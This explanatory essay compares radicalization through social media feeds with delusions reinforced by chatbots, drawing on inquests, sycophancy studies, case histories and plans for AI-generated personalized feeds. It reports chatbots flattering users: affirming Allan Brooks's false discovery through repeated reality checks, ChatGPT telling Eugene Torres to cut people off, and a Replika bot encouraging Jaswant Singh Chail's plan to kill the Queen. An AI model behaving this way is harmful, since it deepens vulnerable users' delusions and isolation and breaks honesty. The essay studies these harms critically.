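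According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time in automated tests on psychosis and mania, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the definition of good behaviour.

Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, but they had too few of these conversations for a reliable comparison with GPT-4o, and some may date from before the update. The conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a recent model, so the problem had become rare but had not disappeared. Models may also correct people with delusions less often than they correct other users, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate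 agreement with users who seemed closed to disagreement.

Asking the chatbot to be honest does not reliably correct a delusion, as Brooks's 50 requests for a reality check show. His experience suggests checking the claim in a new conversation, preferably with memory switched off, or with another person.

### What have inquiries found about feeds?

The closest parallel for recommenders is the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017. In the six months before her death, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and about 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded in 2022 that she died from an act of self-harm "while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some of this material without her requesting it, and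 that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

That is a formal finding of causation, which most of the chatbot cases lack. But a coroner decides what probably happened to one person, and can't observe what a depressed girl would have done with a different feed. The inquest concerned self-harm, not extremism, but the process resembles the one people fear in radicalization, where a vulnerable person shows interest in something and is then shown more of it.

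The findings on extremism itself are weaker. The New Zealand royal commission on the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks reported that the gunman called YouTube a far more significant source of information and inspiration than far-right websites. His statement doesn't separate the videos he searched for from those YouTube recommended. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting and recommending Islamic State content. The court ruled only on legal responsibility and did not decide whether recommendations had radicalized anyone.

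In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot made by Replika had encouraged him. A British court heard that he had applied for military jobs to get close to the royal family before he created the chatbot. It also heard evidence that he was psychotic, so his case partly fits both online radicalization and delusions fed by a chatbot.

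### How do the two compare?

| | Radicalization through feeds | Delusions fed by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | A small minority do most extreme viewing; nobody knows how many a feed converted | 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs each week; nobody knows how many the chatbot made ill |
| Prior vulnerability | Heavy viewers often held hostile views beforehand | Common, but some patients had no known history |
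| Private or shared | Shared with creators and other followers | Mostly private |
| Speed | Usually months or years | Sometimes weeks |
| Causal evidence | Audits and experiments find little average effect; one inquest found that content contributed to a death | Case histories and logs, without comparison groups |

The difference in speed may be partly an illusion, because journalists and doctors are more likely to report a sudden collapse than a slow one. The social difference is better supported. Radicalization usually gives a person new company, such as a channel's other fans or a named movement, while a delusional spiral often isolates them. Torres's chatbot told him to cut people off, and another ChatGPT user, James, spent $900 on a computer to free the chatbot from OpenAI and kept the project secret, as Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support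 from each other* (2026) recounts.

Group beliefs need to make sense to more than one person, which limits how peculiar they can become. A chatbot will affirm a belief that nobody else holds, and can then be the only outside support for it. Other people are less likely to accept such a belief, so they can sometimes help end the delusion. James recognized himself in a newspaper article about Brooks, and now helps run Human Line, a support group with around 200 members. He values the group because its members disagree with him, which ChatGPT never did.

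Delusions fed by chatbots can also draw in other people. Brooks's friends came to believe in his discovery, and one said he was a little jealous. Some people who shared a mystical belief called "spiralism" with their chatbots tried to recruit others through posts, newsletters and books. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), summarizing reporting by The Verge, notes that many of their accounts got little or no response.

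### Which came first, the chatbot or the illness?

Chatbots may attract people who are already becoming ill. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk about them, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Heavy use would then be an early symptom. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco who has treated twelve hospitalized patients, takes a middle position. In remarks quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says the technology might not introduce the delusion, but accepts what the person says as true and "reflects it back".

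The content of the delusions doesn't settle whether chatbots cause them, because a chatbot could change what a delusion is about without changing who develops one. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found three recurring themes: a revelation about reality, a sentient or divine AI, and a romantic bond with it. Morrin points out in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that these resemble much older kinds of delusion. As early as 1919, patients were describing machines they believed controlled their thoughts.

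The best evidence against this view comes from patients with no earlier signs of illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks, he was convinced that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported this belief. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. However, a first manic episode often occurs in a person's twenties and can start without warning, so one case can't show that this man would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

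Timing would help to distinguish the explanations. With patients' permission, researchers could compare complete chat logs with medical records and relatives' accounts to see whether sleeplessness and strange ideas appeared before or after heavy chatbot use. They could also track first admissions for psychosis. If chatbots only supply new themes for delusions, the number of admissions should stay the same while more of them involve AI. If chatbots make additional people ill, admissions should rise in the age groups that use them most heavily, and more steeply after the release of an unusually sycophantic model.

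Companies could learn more from the comparisons they already make between versions of a model. If a million users received each version, about 700 in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week at OpenAI's estimated rate, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15%. Users who were already ill would be divided evenly between the groups, so they could not explain the difference. Researchers would still need to follow up some users outside the chat, because a more agreeable model might only encourage people to reveal delusions they already had.

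## Which limits on reinforcement does generation remove?

The measured effects of feeds on belief are mostly small. Perhaps no stream of content can strengthen beliefs much, in which case chatbots won't either. Or perhaps recommenders were limited by having to select from existing material, in which case chatbots could have larger effects. The table lists six limits that might have restrained recommenders, with a rough verdict on each.

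| Limit | Did it restrain feeds? | Does generation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must already have made the item | Little for common beliefs, a lot for private ones | Yes |
| An item must suit many people, who can report or rebut it | Probably somewhat | Yes, in private chats |
| A video can't answer a viewer's doubt | Probably | Yes, for better or worse |
| Clicks reveal less than stated beliefs | Somewhat | Yes, but feeds are overcoming it too |
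| Repetition bores people | Little, because feeds have plenty of new items | Partly |
| Human companions tire and disagree | Little among like-minded followers | Mostly |

### Someone must already have made the item

The woman who doubts the flu vaccine could never watch all the videos that agree with her. As the earlier calculation about pool size showed, generating more misleading material adds almost nothing when the pool already holds plenty.

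Recommenders may have little to show people with rare beliefs, because creators need an audience. Suppose a creator will keep making videos about a belief only if 500 people watch regularly, and one believer in twenty does. The belief then needs 10,000 holders to sustain a channel. A chatbot doesn't need an audience, so if only one man believes there is a code in vaccine batch numbers, it will still write about the code when he asks.

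A chatbot may be able to agree with a user even when no source does. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Wang and colleagues that traced sycophancy to a model's later layers, where deference to the user overrode facts the model had learned. This suggests that a model can come to agree with a user while it is writing, whatever its training text contained on the subject.

### Have feeds started to generate items for each viewer?

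Social media companies have added AI-made videos to feeds, but other users requested most of them. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made clips, in September 2025. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, describes opening it to find a breakdancing mouse, a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish. Users create and share the clips, so Vibes still selects from a pool of existing videos, though AI makes that pool easy to fill.

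In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that retention on Vibes was "looking good so far". The company also reported that people were generating over ten times as many images and videos in its AI app as before Vibes launched. That figure doesn't measure how much anyone watched, and Meta did not say how many people used the Vibes feed.

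OpenAI opened a similar app, Sora, on 30 September 2025. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the app has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. A Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, says Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store but its downloads then kept falling. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan to bring the app back, so the closure may not be permanent.

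Making a new item for each viewer remains mostly a plan. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in January, Zuckerberg predicted to investors that Meta's apps would soon "even generate great personalized content for you". In July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he promised them "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" from the company's new image and video models. The second statement could mean clips made for one person, or just a much larger pool from which each person sees a different selection.

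*Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a patent application that Google filed in May 2025 and that became public in November 2026. The system would add a channel to a television's home screen and fill it with AI-made shows in which the viewer is the main character. A language model would analyze what the viewer watches most and copy its themes, pacing and narrative structure. Like an ordinary feed, the system could provide shows without the viewer requesting them. The patent examiner rejected the application, though Google can amend it or appeal, and filing it does not commit Google to building anything.

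The application's examples are entertainment, such as a romantic comedy or a story about the World Cup. But the method would work on any viewing history, including one full of videos about vaccine injuries.

Advertising is further ahead. Kuaishou generates video adverts to match users' predicted tastes, and Meta reports that over nine million small businesses use at least one of its AI tools for making adverts. Meta's tools generally produce versions of an advert for the advertiser, and its recommender then determines who sees them.

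### An item must suit many people

A public video needs to make sense to strangers, and some of them may object to it. On X, a higher predicted chance that someone will report a post lowers its score. In the earlier example with invented weights, the sick man's video scored 0.12 and the nurse's scored 0.06. If the predicted chance of a report on the man's video rose from 0.4% to 1%, its score would also fall to 0.06.

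X makes these predictions separately for each user, which weakens this restraint. The woman's doctor might be very likely to report the video, but that barely affects its score in her feed if she and people like her never report such videos. Other people's objections protect her only if moderators remove the video or she reads a rebuttal in the comments. Comments often don't help. The breakdancing mouse post that Dorn saw had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

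Only the user sees the reply in a chat, so only the user can object to it. In the study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, users rated potentially distorting conversations more favourably than usual. The company can still use automated classifiers to search for such conversations, on a scale that no group of outside critics could match.

It is hard to judge how much public scrutiny protected viewers, because none of the feed experiments described earlier removed comments or reports to see whether beliefs grew stronger. The argument that scrutiny matters relies mainly on delusional spirals, in which people such as Allan Brooks built up a belief in private and gave it up after getting an outside opinion.

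### A video can't answer a doubt

Suppose the woman watches a video that blames the vaccine for a man's illness, and she wonders whether he simply caught flu. The video can't respond to her doubt as a chatbot can. She may look up an answer, watch something else or lose interest, and any of these could weaken her suspicion of the vaccine.

A small effect on each doubt could add up. To use invented numbers, if each unanswered doubt had a 20% chance of ending a false belief and reassurance cut this to 5%, the belief's chance of surviving ten doubts would rise from about 11% (0.8¹⁰) to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Brooks received reassurance every time he asked for a reality check.

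The same ability helps chatbots correct beliefs, as in the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. For a person already close to a delusion, though, removing this limit probably matters more than removing the others, because a chatbot, unlike a video, can reassure them the moment they doubt the belief.

### Clicks reveal less than words

A recommender can supply more content that matches a user's beliefs even if the user never states them. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's homepage leaned moderately towards the politics of their automated accounts, which never stated an opinion. But a feed based on viewing alone can also recommend more of what a user watched out of disgust rather than interest.

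Language models are also making this limit less important for recommenders, even without generating new videos. Meta now uses a language model to analyse every public Instagram post in its main feed and Reels, its short-video section, for qualities from topic to tone. In principle, such a model could tell a video that mocks anti-vaccine claims from one that makes them, which would help the app work out why the woman watched it.

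Users can also tell some feeds directly what they want. On Instagram's "Your Algo" page, they can write requests in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that Facebook users can now add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. In the autumn, YouTube introduced Custom Feeds, which let people create very specific homepages.

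People already use these features, whereas the generated shows are still planned. Meta reports over 80% retention among those who engage with its controls, but doesn't give the period or describe what they ask for. The woman could request more videos about vaccine injuries or, if the subject has begun to frighten her, ask for gardening videos instead.

A chatbot differs mainly in that it can adopt a stated belief as its own position. Wang and colleagues, cited by Batista and Griffiths, also found that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. The wide range in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests shows that newer models can do much better. Knowing someone's reasons does much less to make a chatbot's argument persuasive, since tailoring added less than half a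 point to persuasion in the large British study.

Companies have a commercial reason to collect such information anyway. Meta reported that personalizing its chatbot's replies increased engagement in early tests, and it planned to personalize them much further in 2026.

### Repetition bores people

Someone who sees the same video every day will stop watching it, but feeds rarely need to repeat items. Meta says more than half of the posts recommended in Instagram's main feed are now less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. For popular subjects, a shortage of new items can't have limited reinforcement much.

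People can also tire of a subject or a format, and generation doesn't clearly prevent that. A columnist in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* tired of Sora's feed "pretty quickly" but found Vibes "genuinely compelling". The Korean news report *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다…AI 사업 약 42%는 결국 모회사가 중단하는 ‘AI 무덤’* (송, 2026) lists difficulty keeping users among the reasons for Sora's closure. This shows that an endless supply of new videos doesn't guarantee an audience. It is weaker evidence about belief, because people may lose interest in videos of dancing animals much sooner than in a threat to their families.

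A conversation can hold a person's attention by developing a story, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's supposed discovery. A feed can approximate this with a series of videos by different people, but those videos won't build on what one viewer said the night before.

### Human companions tire and disagree

Friends need sleep, have other things to talk about, and may say that an idea is wrong. These limits mattered less for radicalization through feeds, because someone who joins the fans of an extremist channel gains companions who share the belief and can take turns discussing it.

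Someone with a private belief has no such group, but a chatbot can take its place at any hour. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues showed that people can grow closer to a chatbot within days, even if it has no memory of them.

However, a chatbot can disagree, and Google's Gemini helped end Brooks's belief by doing so. A group of friends may differ from a chatbot mainly in variety, since several friends are unlikely to make the same mistake for three weeks. A single conversation can carry an early mistake into every later reply.

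### What still holds reinforcement back?

Generation leaves some limits on reinforcement in place. People with settled views have less to learn from another conversation. Most users also have other sources, which protect them best from reinforcement while they are still undecided.

Persuasion also fades. If the effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured faded at a steady rate, half of what remained disappeared every two to four months.

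The total effect therefore depends heavily on how often someone returns. Suppose a conversation with an agreeable chatbot makes an attitude 2.7 points more extreme, as in the first two experiments by Rathje and colleagues, and half of any effect fades every three months. The total would level off at about 13 points with one conversation a month and at about 50 with one a week. These totals are probably much too high, because they assume that the fiftieth conversation adds as much as the first. If later conversations mostly repeat the same points, the total could stay close to the effect of a single conversation.

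Each of these restraints is stronger for some people than for others. Someone with a new suspicion, few friends and a habit of talking to a chatbot every night lacks most of them.

### Does generation add limits of its own?

Developers train chatbots partly to give correct answers, whereas engagement rankings such as X's ignore accuracy. The woman may therefore meet more resistance from a chatbot than from a feed full of people who share her view.

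Training for accuracy works best when there is a published answer to learn from. Thousands of articles cover the evidence on vaccines and autism, but none covers whether the woman's cousin fell ill by coincidence or whether a man's colleagues are spying on him. Accuracy training therefore limits reinforcement least for private beliefs, which are also the beliefs that an unlimited supply of new material reinforces most. The limit also depends on the company's choices. In April 2025, OpenAI weakened it by changing how it combined its training signals.

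Rules about what a chatbot must refuse are another restraint, but they worked unreliably in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. They also tend to cover dangerous acts, so a false belief that threatens nobody may not trigger a refusal, however firmly someone holds it.

Chatbots also tend to give similar answers to different people. A YouTube viewer can choose between thousands of creators, but millions of people use the same few models. If those models lean towards expert opinion, they will cause a general shift towards it rather than reinforce both sides' existing beliefs. Sycophancy works against this by making the answer depend on who asks. A chatbot can give everyone much the same facts about the flu vaccine and still tell each of two quarrelling sisters that the other was at fault.

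Finally, one company is answerable for everything its chatbot writes, whereas a video platform can blame its creators. The company can also correct a fault in one place, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update within days. A video platform could not persuade a million creators to change their tone that quickly. However, the faulty update reached everyone just as quickly.

### Was supply ever the problem?

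Removing a limit has no effect if something else was already stricter. In its simplest form:

hours watched = the smaller of hours wanted and hours available

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 980 want no extreme or delusional material. Another 15 want two hours a week about a popular conspiracy theory, on which thousands of videos exist, and the other five want two hours a week about private beliefs that no video covers. The group therefore watches 30 hours of this material a week. If supply becomes unlimited, the total rises to 40, and the five people with private beliefs account for the whole increase. The average rises by 36 seconds a week per person, which an experiment that measures only averages would almost certainly miss.

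The view that generation changes little relies on the finding that few of Chen and colleagues' participants watched any extreme videos in 2020, even though such videos were free and plentiful. Munger and Phillips attribute the audience for these videos to existing demand, and the experiments with counterfactual bots fit this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary chatbots brought people's decisions closer together also supports the view that generation changes little.

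Sora's short life is weaker evidence for the same view. Videos made by other people were enough to keep Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, watching. He said he became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, according to Constantin.

The first argument for the opposing view is that the formula wrongly treats demand as fixed. A system can create demand, as when people who switched on X's algorithm began to follow accounts it had shown them. Chatbots can also create it in people who came to them for other reasons. Eugene Torres first used a chatbot for spreadsheets, and Brooks began with a question about pi. Neither was looking for a delusion, so the lack of interest that keeps most people away from extremist channels would not have protected them.

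Private beliefs are also far more common than the five people in the example suggest. Few people think they have discovered a new mathematics, but almost everyone has an opinion about a quarrel with a sister, a boss's motives or a business idea. No creator makes videos about one viewer's private affairs, so feeds could not address these beliefs, and until recently people could only ask friends and relatives, who might disagree. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment tested a belief of this kind. An endorsing chatbot left people more certain that they had been right in a conflict than a critical chatbot did.

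The two views therefore disagree more about whether small private effects matter than about extremism. If ordinary chatbots make people more certain of their judgments about their own lives, the usual result will be an apology that is never made or a bad investment, and only occasionally a hospital admission. Surveys of political opinion would not detect any of these effects.

The woman who doubts the flu vaccine holds beliefs of both kinds. Thousands of videos already support her general suspicion, and a chatbot is more likely to challenge it than many of those videos are. No videos address her belief that the vaccine made her cousin ill, so the chatbot's answer may be the only one she gets.
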